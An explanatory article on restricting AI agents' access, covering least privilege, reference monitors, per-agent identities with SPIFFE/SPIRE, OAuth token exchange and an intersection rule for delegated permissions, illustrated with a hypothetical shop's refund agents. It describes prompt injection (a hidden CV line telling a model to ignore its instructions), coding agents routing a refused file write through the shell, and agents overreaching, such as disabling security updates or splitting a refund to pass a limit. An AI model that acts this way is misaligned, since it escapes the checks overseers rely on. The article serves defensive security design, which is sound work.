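# Restricting what AI agents can access: separate identities, protected core systems and refusal by default

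## Access control and why AI agents make it harder

Access control is the part of computer security concerned with which people and programs may read, change or use which parts of a system. Much of its theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when many users began to share one computer. It now also has to cover AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human supervision. The damage an agent can do depends on what its accounts, keys and tools let it reach.

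In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

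### How a tool call travels

A language model on its own only produces text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns probabilities for the next one. The model changes nothing in the world and keeps nothing between sessions. The software around the model turns it into an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding", which equips the model with tools and may coordinate several sub-agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent more briefly as a model that calls tools in a loop.

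A hypothetical shop has 40,000 customer accounts and three agents. The ticket agent reads and summarises customers' support tickets. The planning agent reads the summaries and decides what to do next. The refund agent pays refunds of up to £200. The shop also has core systems, meaning systems whose compromise would undo the other protections or cause severe harm. These are the identity service, the permission rules, the audit log and the main database that holds the accounts. None of the agents needs direct access to them. The refund agent is a borderline case under the six agencies' advice because it moves money. The shop set the £200 limit to try to keep the task low-risk.

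Suppose a kettle arrives broken and the planning agent asks the refund agent to refund £45. The refund agent's model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text requesting that a program do something. Here it names a tool, an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet. The scaffolding reads the text, attaches the refund agent's credential (a key, certificate or token that proves who the agent is or what it may do) and sends the request to the shop's refund service. The service pays or refuses, the scaffolding adds its text response to the model's input, and the model picks its next action. Li and colleagues compare the tool call to a system call, the fixed interface through which an ordinary program asks an operating system for files or a network connection. The comparison is useful because it shows that a check can go between the model's text and its effect.

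The check has two parts, which people often confuse. Authentication checks that a requester is who it claims to be, and authorisation decides whether that requester may do what it asks. If the refund agent presents its own key and asks for £450, authentication succeeds and authorisation should fail. If a thief presents a stolen copy of the key and asks for £45, both checks pass and the thief gets the money. Each of the shop's agents should be a principal, the security term for a person, program or agent that holds permissions and is accountable for their use.

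### The principles of 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles were meant to help designers make flaws fewer and less serious. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four of the principles matter most for agents, along with the protected subsystem, a structure from the same paper.

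Least privilege is the rule that each program or user holds only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. An agent misreading a ticket is one such error. The rule also means that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it. For example, if only one of a shop's agents can issue refunds, investigators can trace a run of strange refunds to that agent.

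"Fail-safe defaults" is the paper's name for refusal by default: the system denies a request unless someone has granted permission for it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that a mistaken refusal is noticed quickly because it gets in someone's way, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed. If the shop lists what the refund agent may do and forgets to include reading the planning agent's tasks, refunds stop, customers complain, and somebody corrects the list that afternoon. If the shop instead allows everything except a list of forbidden actions, and forgets to forbid exporting customer addresses, refunds go out as usual and the gap stays open until someone uses it.

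The argument that refusals expose mistakes assumes that somebody notices them, which is less certain when the requester is an agent. A clerk who cannot open a file calls the help desk, but an agent may just try another tool. In experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that a file write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The refusal then fails to prevent the write, and quite possibly no person ever hears of it. An organization that relies on refusals to expose its mistakes therefore has to record them and have someone read the record.

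The coding agents broke the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this principle that a system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses a stored approval, since the requester's authority may have changed.

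Separation of privilege means that a sensitive action needs approval from two separate parties, just as a bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys held by different people. A single accident, deception or breach of trust is then not enough to trigger the action. For example, the shop could let the refund agent propose a refund above £200, but pay it only once a member of staff confirms.

A protected subsystem is a set of programs and data. Only those programs can access the data, and everything else must call them at fixed entry points. This allows rules that ordinary read and write permissions cannot express. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples include a file that can be changed only if two users agree, and one whose users can get the average of its entries but not the entries themselves. The shop's refund service works this way. The refund agent cannot open the payment records, but it can submit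 an order number and an amount. The service's own code rejects any amount over £200, whatever the model wrote.

### The reference monitor

Three years before that paper, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the component that would do the checking. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed a harder opponent, a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program he liked. The assumption suits AI agents well, since an agent that goes wrong already has valid access to the system.

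Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. He drew the list as a matrix, with requesters in the rows and the things they ask for in the columns. The shop's matrix is small:

| | Support tickets | Ticket summaries | Refund tasks | Refund service | Core systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
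| Ticket agent | read | write | | | |
| Planning agent | | read | write | | |
| Refund agent | | | read | pay up to £200 | |

An empty cell means the system refuses access. The last column is empty for every agent. The refund service, which is ordinary software, looks up orders in the database for the refund agent.

For such a monitor to deserve trust, Anderson set three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can grant itself anything.
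- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds to believe that it works.

His example of failure was a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with this restriction turned off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

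Li and colleagues apply the same requirements to rules in an agent's prompt and find that such rules meet none of them. If the shop writes "never refund more than £200" into the refund agent's standing instructions, later text may lead the model to ignore the rule. Nothing forces the model to check the rule before each payment, and no one can test the model on every input it might receive. The same limit in the refund service's code can meet all three requirements if the code is short, no agent can edit it and the money can't be paid out any other way.

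A working monitor still has limits. Anderson's version assumes that the system has identified its users correctly and that someone protects the machines and the lines between them. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls before they run, cannot enforce a rule that its policy lacks. It can also do harm while following its rules, for instance if an attacker has corrupted the directory where it looks up an address.

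Li and colleagues examined how much of this protection present agents have by taking 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looking for the equivalent of each in agents. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and that 65 were missing, most of them protections. They attribute this to a difference in assumptions: operating-system designers assume a running program may be hostile, while the makers of agents treated the model as a cooperative component. The count depends on the researchers' own classification, and their experiments cover coding agents that by default run with a developer's full authority, which is far more than the shop has to give its agents.

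### What is different about agents

Database software handles commands differently from data such as a customer's name, but a language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document the agent opens as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may follow it as a command although it is part of the data.

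This is prompt injection, in which material an agent reads contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. NIST calls it "agent hijacking" when such text leads an agent into harmful actions. Anyone who can open a support ticket at the shop can attempt it.

In his title, David C compares prompt injection to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by writing queries so that the database never treats the input as a command. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it, and he considers the model permanently vulnerable to this, calling it "inherently confusable". Developers can make attacks harder by training models to put instructions ahead of data, or by marking the data more clearly. But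 he tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to put more effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents need some of the instructions that arrive from outside, so a system cannot simply filter them all out. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising one software issue may learn from the page that the issue depends on another, and sensibly read both. Whether a new instruction is helpful or a hijacking attempt depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and agents today have poor information about where instructions come from. Nor can a model safely be relied on to monitor itself, because even if a monitor decides correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the inputs it gets wrong.

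David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The shop's division of work between agents partly follows this rule. Strangers write the tickets and cannot issue refunds, so the agent that reads the tickets cannot issue refunds either. The protection is incomplete because the ticket agent sends its summaries to the planning agent, and a summary can contain a planted instruction.

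Least privilege also depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. The maker of a phone app knows roughly what the app does and can declare its permissions when the user installs it. An agent may have only a request in plain language. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but working them out from its input is now risky because that input contains text from strangers. Wiping the input and starting again is secure but loses useful work.

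*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarizes the replies and invites further comments. *Kairos* (2026), another design for monitoring agents, argues that no one can fully specify intent in advance, so a monitor that can only answer yes or no must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

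That seems right for a general assistant with a browser and a mailbox. Unpredictability is much less of a problem for the refund agent, whose row in the matrix has two entries that the shop could write down today. It comes largely from the breadth of the agent's job, which the operator can narrow.

Agents' speed and number make each of these errors more damaging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that some can start sub-agents. An operator can also run many copies of the same agent. If the refund agent made one payment a second at its £200 ceiling, it would pay out £720,000 in an hour, and each payment would be within its permission. Staff who read the log at the end of the day would find the problem far too late.

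### Three sources of harm

An outsider may be steering the agent, most obviously through prompt injection. NIST also lists corrupted training data and backdoors deliberately planted in the model. Authentication does not detect any of this because the agent's key is genuine.

The agent may also overreach in pursuit of its task, even without an attacker. NIST treats this as a separate risk, in which uncompromised models threaten a system by exploiting loopholes in their instructions or pursuing the wrong objective. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. In the shop, a refund agent might pay a £450 claim as three refunds of £150 to close the ticket.

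Or the people who set up the system may have configured it wrongly. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical organisation, similar to the shop, whose agent sorts support tickets. Staff add a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and grant broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, so it can continue to invoke sensitive account functions, and poor separation lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario shows how such an attack could work, not how often it happens, though several of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine also involved breaches of least privilege.

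In that scenario an outsider did the damage, and the configuration determined how far it went. The distinction matters when the shop chooses which defenses to work on. A model that resists planted instructions helps against outsiders but doesn't fix an overly broad permission. Stronger authentication stops impostors, but not a genuine agent that someone has hijacked or that overreaches on its own. A tight limit on what the agent can reach protects against both hijacking and overreach, because it applies whatever the reason for the request. However, the limit has to be set correctly, and a mistake in the permission rules can remove both protections at once.

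## Giving each agent its own identity

To limit what a particular agent can reach, a system must be able to identify that agent. When a refund request arrives, the shop's refund service must find the requester's row in the matrix, so it has to tell the refund agent apart from the planning agent, a member of staff and a stranger. Many organisations don't give their agents separate identities. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments, reports that people commonly get agents working by handing over their own personal or company logins.

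### Borrowed logins and shared keys

Suppose the shop's head of support runs all three agents under her own login. This works at first because she already has permission to read tickets and approve refunds. But if forty refunds then go to the same bank card, the log will show her name beside each of them, and nobody will be able to tell from it whether she, an agent or a thief made the payments. NIST considers this uncertainty a particular problem for financial transactions and health information, which need non-repudiation, meaning evidence good enough that whoever carried out a transaction cannot later deny it.

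The only way to stop the payments is to change her password, which disconnects her and all three agents. The borrowed login has also given the ticket agent her permissions all along, which removed the separation between reading tickets and paying refunds.

A service key, a long secret string that a program sends with its requests, has most of the same faults. A shop in a hurry might create one key and copy it to all three agents. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who sent it, gives broad access to the service, and often ends up in configuration files and logs where many people can read it. A thief needs only the worst-protected copy to do everything that any of the agents can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that a thief acting under a trusted agent's name is hard to detect, because monitoring tools look for unusual behaviour and the name is familiar.

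It is hard to know how many organisations are in this position. JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US, and its co-founder writes in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* (2026) that non-human identities outnumber employees at 83 per cent of organisations, while only 21 per cent have controls to govern them. JumpCloud sells identity-management software, so it gains if readers find those numbers alarming. The figures are also weak evidence about agents in particular, because "non-human identities" usually includes ordinary scripts and service accounts.

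The joint guidance advises developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. Operators should keep a trusted registry of agents and apply refusal by default, rejecting any agent or key that the registry does not list, even if the key is well formed.

### Registering an agent

The shop's entry for the refund agent might record its name, a one-sentence purpose, its role, the version of its model and standing instructions, a named owner and an expiry date. The owner is responsible for the agent, and staff call them when it does something wrong.

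The last two fields help prevent an agent's access from being forgotten. In the pattern ITPro describes, a team gives an agent access through an existing account to prove that it is useful. The trial becomes everyday operation, the original token stays active, and the person who set it up changes jobs. When an employee leaves, a manager normally has their accounts closed, but nothing prompts anyone to close an agent's account unless somebody sets an expiry date. If the refund agent's entry expires after six months, the owner has to decide whether the shop still needs the agent.

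The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running. A running agent that isn't in the registry may be a forgotten experiment or an intruder. If an entry has no running agent, someone could take over the unused identity. The shop can make this comparison by hand, but a large company can't, particularly if its software suppliers add agents to products it already uses.

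### Issuing a certificate with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A registry lists what should be running. Before the refund agent gets a credential, something has to check that the program asking for it is the registered one. This check is called attestation, and the joint guidance describes it as agents proving that they run expected, unmodified code.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it contains no language model.) In the shop it would work like this:

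1. The operator writes a registration entry. The entry gives the name "refund agent" to a program that runs on the payments machine, under a certain user account, from a software package with a certain hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The refund agent's scaffolding asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password. The helper asks the operating system which program is at the other end of the connection, and looks up that program's account and package.
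4. If these match the entry, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate, which is a statement signed by the server that ties the agent's name to that key. The shop has set certificates to last ten minutes.
5. The refund agent calls the refund service and proves that it holds the private key, without revealing it. The service checks the server's signature, reads the name and finds the agent's row in the matrix.
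6. The helper obtains a new certificate before the old one expires, and keeps doing so while the entry exists.
7. To retire the agent, the operator deletes the entry. Renewals stop, and the last certificate runs out within ten minutes.

A program that fetches its keys from a safe store normally needs a password for the store, which someone has to keep in a file where a thief could find it. With SPIRE, the third step removes the need for that password. The private key should also stay in the scaffolding and never appear in the text the model reads, because a planted instruction could make the model repeat it.

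Some services accept only tokens, which are signed statements that an agent sends along with its request. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, like a cinema ticket. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a key, so that a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. (OAuth, the usual standard for issuing tokens, matters most when an agent acts for a particular person, which is the subject of the next section.)

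For calls between agents, and from agents to services, the joint guidance recommends mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are. The guidance says this ensures non-repudiation, which is too strong a claim. Each side can verify the other while they are connected, but the individual messages carry no signature that an outsider could check later. If the shop wants proof that the planning agent ordered a particular refund, the agent has to sign the order. The guidance separately recommends signed commands.

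Besides deleting a retired agent's SPIRE entry, the shop must remove any accounts the agent has elsewhere, perhaps with the company that processes card payments. Booth and colleagues suggest the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems. The shop should keep the old name in its records and never reuse it, so that a later investigator doesn't confuse two agents.

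### What attestation proves

When SPIRE issues the refund agent's certificate, the shop learns that a program with the registered fingerprint started on the registered machine under the registered account. These checks stop a thief's program on another computer, or an altered version of the scaffolding, from obtaining the agent's name.

Attestation reveals much less about what the agent will do. Prompt injection changes the text the model reads but not the program, so a hijacked refund agent passes attestation as easily as one that hasn't been hijacked. The fingerprint covers only what is in the package, so if the shop keeps the agent's standing instructions in a separate file, someone can rewrite them without changing the fingerprint. If the model runs on its maker's computers, as most large models do, attestation on the shop's machine covers the scaffolding but not the model.

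The joint guidance illustrates how a sound identity can even mislead. A hypothetical organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent did take those actions, and this delays discovery.

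Attestation also depends on the operating system. The helper relies on what the operating system reports, so an intruder who controls it can obtain the identity of any agent registered on that machine. This is one reason to be wary of running agents on employees' own computers. NIST reports that many developers prefer this, and that many people expect cloud services to offer better protection, including identity checks that start from a security chip. For agents that run locally, NIST suggests a tightly controlled container to limit what the agent can access.

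The shop has to choose how tightly to tie each agent's identity to its software. If the refund agent's entry includes the package's hash, every update to the agent requires a new entry, and refunds stop if someone forgets to create it. Leaving out the hash avoids this, but then any program that someone manages to run under the refund account gets the agent's identity. The shop should include the hash for the refund agent despite the extra work, because that agent pays out money and probably changes seldom. For the ticket agent, checking the account and machine may be enough.

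### How long a credential should last

If a thief steals a key as soon as it is issued, a key valid for 90 days can be used for 12,960 times as long as one valid for ten minutes. The average ratio is the same for thefts at random moments, because on average half of each key's life remains.

The calculation assumes that nobody notices the theft. If the shop discovers it after a day and revokes the long-lived key, the thief has still had 144 times as long as with a ten-minute key. Revocation also has to reach every service that accepts the key, whereas an expiry date is written into the certificate and works even if the theft goes unnoticed.

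How much money a short key lifetime saves depends on how fast the thief takes refunds. A thief who takes one £200 refund an hour to avoid attention would collect £432,000 with a key that lasts 90 days, but only £200 with one that lasts ten minutes. At one refund a second, the thief would take £120,000 in ten minutes, so the shop also needs a limit on how fast refunds can go out. A short lifetime is little help if the intruder stays on the machine, because they can take the new key at each renewal.

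Agents depend more on the identity service when their certificates are short-lived. If the helper renews each ten-minute certificate halfway through its life, every running agent needs 288 new certificates a day, compared with one every 45 days for the 90-day key. An outage of slightly over five minutes could begin to stop agents, and after ten minutes none of them would have a valid certificate. With one-hour certificates, every agent could keep working through a half-hour outage, and the lifetime would still be 2,160 times shorter than 90 days. One hour seems reasonable for the ticket agent, with ten minutes reserved for the agent that pays out money.

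### One identity per type, per copy or per task

So far the refund agent has been a single thing, but a busy shop would run several copies of each agent. Say it runs ten copies of the ticket agent, two of the planning agent and four of the refund agent, and that it handles 2,000 tickets a day, 100 of which end in a refund. It could then issue identities at three levels:

| | Identities | After a theft | Main cost |
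|---|---|---|---|
| Per type of agent | 3 | Cutting off the identity stops every copy | Logs can't tell the copies apart |
| Per running copy | 16 | The other copies keep working | The registry changes whenever a copy starts or stops |
| Per task | 4,100 a day | The thief can act on one ticket or order | Every task waits for the identity service |

Giving each copy its own identity helps with investigation and shutdown, but it doesn't reduce what a thief can do at first. All four refund agents may pay up to £200, so a thief with any one of their keys can do the same. Only the per-task identity limits the thief further, because the shop can issue it for one order and one amount.

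SPIRE fits the first two levels better than the third. Copies that match the same entry receive the same name, so the operator has to distinguish them, for example by giving each copy its own entry. But one copy of the refund agent may handle dozens of orders in a row without restarting, and attestation doesn't distinguish one order from the next because the program is the same. To give each task its own identity, the shop needs a second credential, such as a token that is tied to one order and expires when the refund is paid.

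The joint guidance calls for a distinct identity for "each agent" without saying whether that means each type or each copy. Its advice to compare the registry with the live set of agents suggests it means each copy. It also recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and credentials issued when needed for high-impact actions. Together, these recommendations suggest that the shop should manage permissions by type and identity by copy. Staff then maintain only three rows in the permissions matrix, and each copy has its own key so that staff can trace it and shut it down. The refund agent also gets a token for each order, which adds only about 100 tokens a day. Doing the same for the other two agents would add 4,000 tokens a day for agents that cannot pay anyone.

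### Copies of one model can share a fault

Once every copy has its own identity, the copies can check each other. The joint guidance recommends approval by multiple agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by both agents and a human for high stakes. The shop might require two refund agents, each with its own key, to approve any refund over £100. This nominally meets Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege.

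But two copies of one model have the same training and so share many weaknesses, and if they read the same ticket, they also read any instruction planted in it. Separate certificates show that two programs approved the refund, but not that they did so independently.

A second approval catches less fraud when the two copies tend to make the same errors. Suppose that each copy wrongly approves 5 per cent of fraudulent claims. If p is that error rate and r is the correlation between the copies' errors, the chance that both approve a given fraudulent claim is p² + r × p(1 − p). If the errors are independent (r = 0), this is 0.25 per cent, or one claim in 400. If the copies always fail together (r = 1), it is 5 per cent, or one in 20, and the second approval adds nothing. At r = 0.5, about one in 38 gets through, more than ten times the independent rate.

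The operator would have to measure the true correlation for any pair of agents. It is probably below 1 for ordinary slips, because the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may act differently on identical prompts. A second copy will therefore catch some of these slips. A deliberate attacker is harder to catch, because he can keep rewording a ticket until it works, and wording that reliably fools one copy will quite likely fool the other.

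A second check is more useful to the shop if it can fail in a different way from the first. Ordinary code can confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid at least the amount claimed and that nobody has already refunded it, and no wording in a ticket will change the result. A second agent that sees only the order record won't encounter instructions planted in the customer's text. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, but the shop would need to test that before relying on it.

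### NIST's concept paper and what followed

Most of these choices have no official answer yet. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. They proposed a project to build working examples from commercial products. It would cover agents inside organisations, where the operator has most control, and initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

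Comments closed on 2 April. Over 600 formal responses came in, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo told another conference that most came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). He also said that respondents disagreed over whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that the larger group favoured extensions.

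*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) takes the opposing view, calling the usual identity protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of short-lived agents that depend on one another. It argues that these protocols were designed for people and for machines that seldom change. That objection is weak for the shop, where one operator registers every agent and controls every machine, and certificates can already expire within minutes. It is more persuasive when agents from different companies deal with each other, since no single registry covers them all. NIST's project set aside part of that problem at the start.

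In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. (The project's title now refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term for AI.)

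NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The project is supposed to produce a practice guide with example systems and details of how to build them, but the listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the guide as planned. Designers today therefore have NIST's principles and several usable standards, but no reference system that NIST has built and tested.

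NIST has also widened the project to include agents that consumers use, over which a business has far less control. If one of the shop's 40,000 customers gives a shopping agent her password, the shop sees an ordinary login and may be unable to tell that a program is using her account. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, is looking at agent authenticators that would be tied to the user's identity, but NIST says that work is in its early phases.

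## Passing a person's authority to an agent and its sub-agents

An agent with its own identity often acts on someone else's behalf. When a support worker asks the refund agent to pay a customer, the agent has both its own permission to pay refunds and the worker's authority. A program with two sources of authority can use the wrong one, a problem engineers knew about long before AI agents existed.

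### The confused deputy

The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988. Hardy calls it a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, in a system directory. Users could tell the compiler which file to write its debugging notes to. The engineers also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so they let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging notes replaced the billing records.

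The user had no right to change that file, yet every check worked as designed. The compiler was supposed to use the user's authority for the notes and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write any user's notes in the system directory, but some users might have good reason to put them there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

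The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors apply the term to the hypothetical purchasing agent described earlier, because the attacker's carefully worded requests get it to do things an ordinary user could not. The organisation had checked the agent's permissions only once, when deploying it.

Another of their scenarios is closer to Hardy's. An agent installs software updates and can write anywhere on a company's devices. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to delete them.

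The shop has the same weakness if its refund service checks only the refund agent's row in the matrix. Any employee who can message the agent could then obtain a £200 refund, even if they have no right to issue one.

### Impersonation and delegation

To prevent this, the refund service has to know whose authority the agent is using. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published an extension to the OAuth standard for this purpose. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

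Suppose Helen, a support worker, may refund up to £500 on each of the 12 accounts she looks after. If the refund agent impersonates her, its requests reach the refund service as if Helen had sent them. The borrowed login in the previous section is the crudest kind of impersonation. A token can limit the agent to some of her rights or to the next hour. But the service still can't apply the agent's own £200 limit, because it can't tell the agent's requests from hers.

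With delegation, each request includes both Helen's name and that of the refund agent acting for her, so the service can apply her limits and the agent's. Investigators can later separate the refunds she paid herself from those the agent paid for her. The shop should use delegation wherever its software can read both names.

### A token exchange, step by step

A customer with account 1042 has returned a coat, and Helen asks the refund agent to pay back £60. The exchange would go like this:

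1. Helen signs in, and the shop's identity service issues a token that names her. The token is good only at the identity service, so nobody can use it to order a refund directly. It can also contain a "may act" field saying that the refund agent may act for her.
2. Helen's support software passes this token to the refund agent's scaffolding along with the task.
3. The scaffolding sends the identity service two tokens, Helen's as the "subject token" and the agent's own as the "actor token". It also names the service it wants to call and the permission it wants there.
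4. The identity service authenticates the agent, verifies both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Helen in this way. If it didn't authenticate the requester, a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others.
5. The identity service issues a new token. If the new token allows something different from what the agent asked for, the reply has to state what it allows.
6. The agent sends the new token to the refund service with its request for £60.

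In plain words, the new token might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The shop's identity service |
| Subject | Helen |
| Actor | Refund agent, copy 3 |
| Intended recipient | Refund service |
| Scope | Refund up to £60 on account 1042 |
| Expiry | 14:10 today |

Naming the intended recipient in a token limits where a thief can use it, since any other service should reject it. An agent can lose this protection by requesting several scopes at several services at once, because Jones and colleagues explain that such a request covers every scope at every service. If the agent asks to "read" and "refund" at both the order records and the refund service, it has asked for four rights when it probably needs two.

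An OAuth scope is a string of text, and each service defines what its strings mean. OAuth has no built-in way to express pounds or customer accounts, so the shop has to invent a string for "up to £60 on account 1042" and write the code in the refund service that enforces it. The standard also doesn't specify how much authority the identity service should grant. An identity service that gave the agent Helen's full £500 on all 12 accounts would still comply.

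### The intersection rule

The shop therefore needs its own rule for filling in the scope. The agent should be able to take an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it and the task needs it. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that meet each condition, the agent's effective permission is E = U ∩ A ∩ T.

The intersection consists of the smallest amount limit and only the accounts that appear in every set. The table shows how much this reduces the possible loss, assuming one refund per account.

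| | Limit per refund | Accounts | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's permission | £500 | 12 | £6,000 |
| The refund agent's permission | £200 | 40,000 | £8,000,000 |
| Allowed by both | £200 | 12 | £2,400 |
| Allowed by both and needed for the task | £60 | 1 | £60 |

If account 1042 is not one of Helen's 12, the refund service refuses the request, because both her permission and the agent's must cover the account, and only the agent's does. If the coat cost £300, the agent's £200 limit blocks the refund, and Helen has to issue it herself.

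Hardy's compiler did damage because it in effect combined its own permissions with its user's. Restricting it to the permissions they shared would have broken it, because it had to write to a statistics file that its users couldn't touch. The refund agent similarly has to read the list of refund tasks, which Helen may have no right to open. It should read the list with its own token and use the delegated token only for her refund, so that each request shows whose authority it relies on.

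*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) comes close to the intersection rule. It defines delegation as letting another party exercise a subset of one's rights, and recommends that services consider the user and the current actor together when access is sensitive. But it leaves each organisation to decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular person. The shop also has to set the task's own limit.

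A limit on each refund doesn't limit how many refunds the agent can make, so at one a second it could pay out £36,000 in ten minutes even with this £60 token. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that looks up an agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human staff. It then reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential. Without the reservation, two copies of the refund agent asking at the same moment could both find that £60 remained, and both could pay.

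### When work passes to sub-agents

Helen might reach the refund agent through the planning agent. Suppose she asks the planning agent to settle complaints on three of her accounts, for up to £150 each. The planning agent decides on £60 for the coat and hands that task to the refund agent. The permission should shrink at each step, from Helen's £500 on 12 accounts to £150 on three for the planning agent and £60 on one for the refund agent.

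The intersection rule gives this result if the identity service applies it at every step. Let P₀ be Helen's permission and Pₙ the permission of the nth agent in the chain. Then Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ∩ Aₙ ∩ Tₙ, where Aₙ is what that agent may do and Tₙ is what its part of the task needs. An intersection can't be larger than any of its sets, so no agent can have more permission than the one before it.

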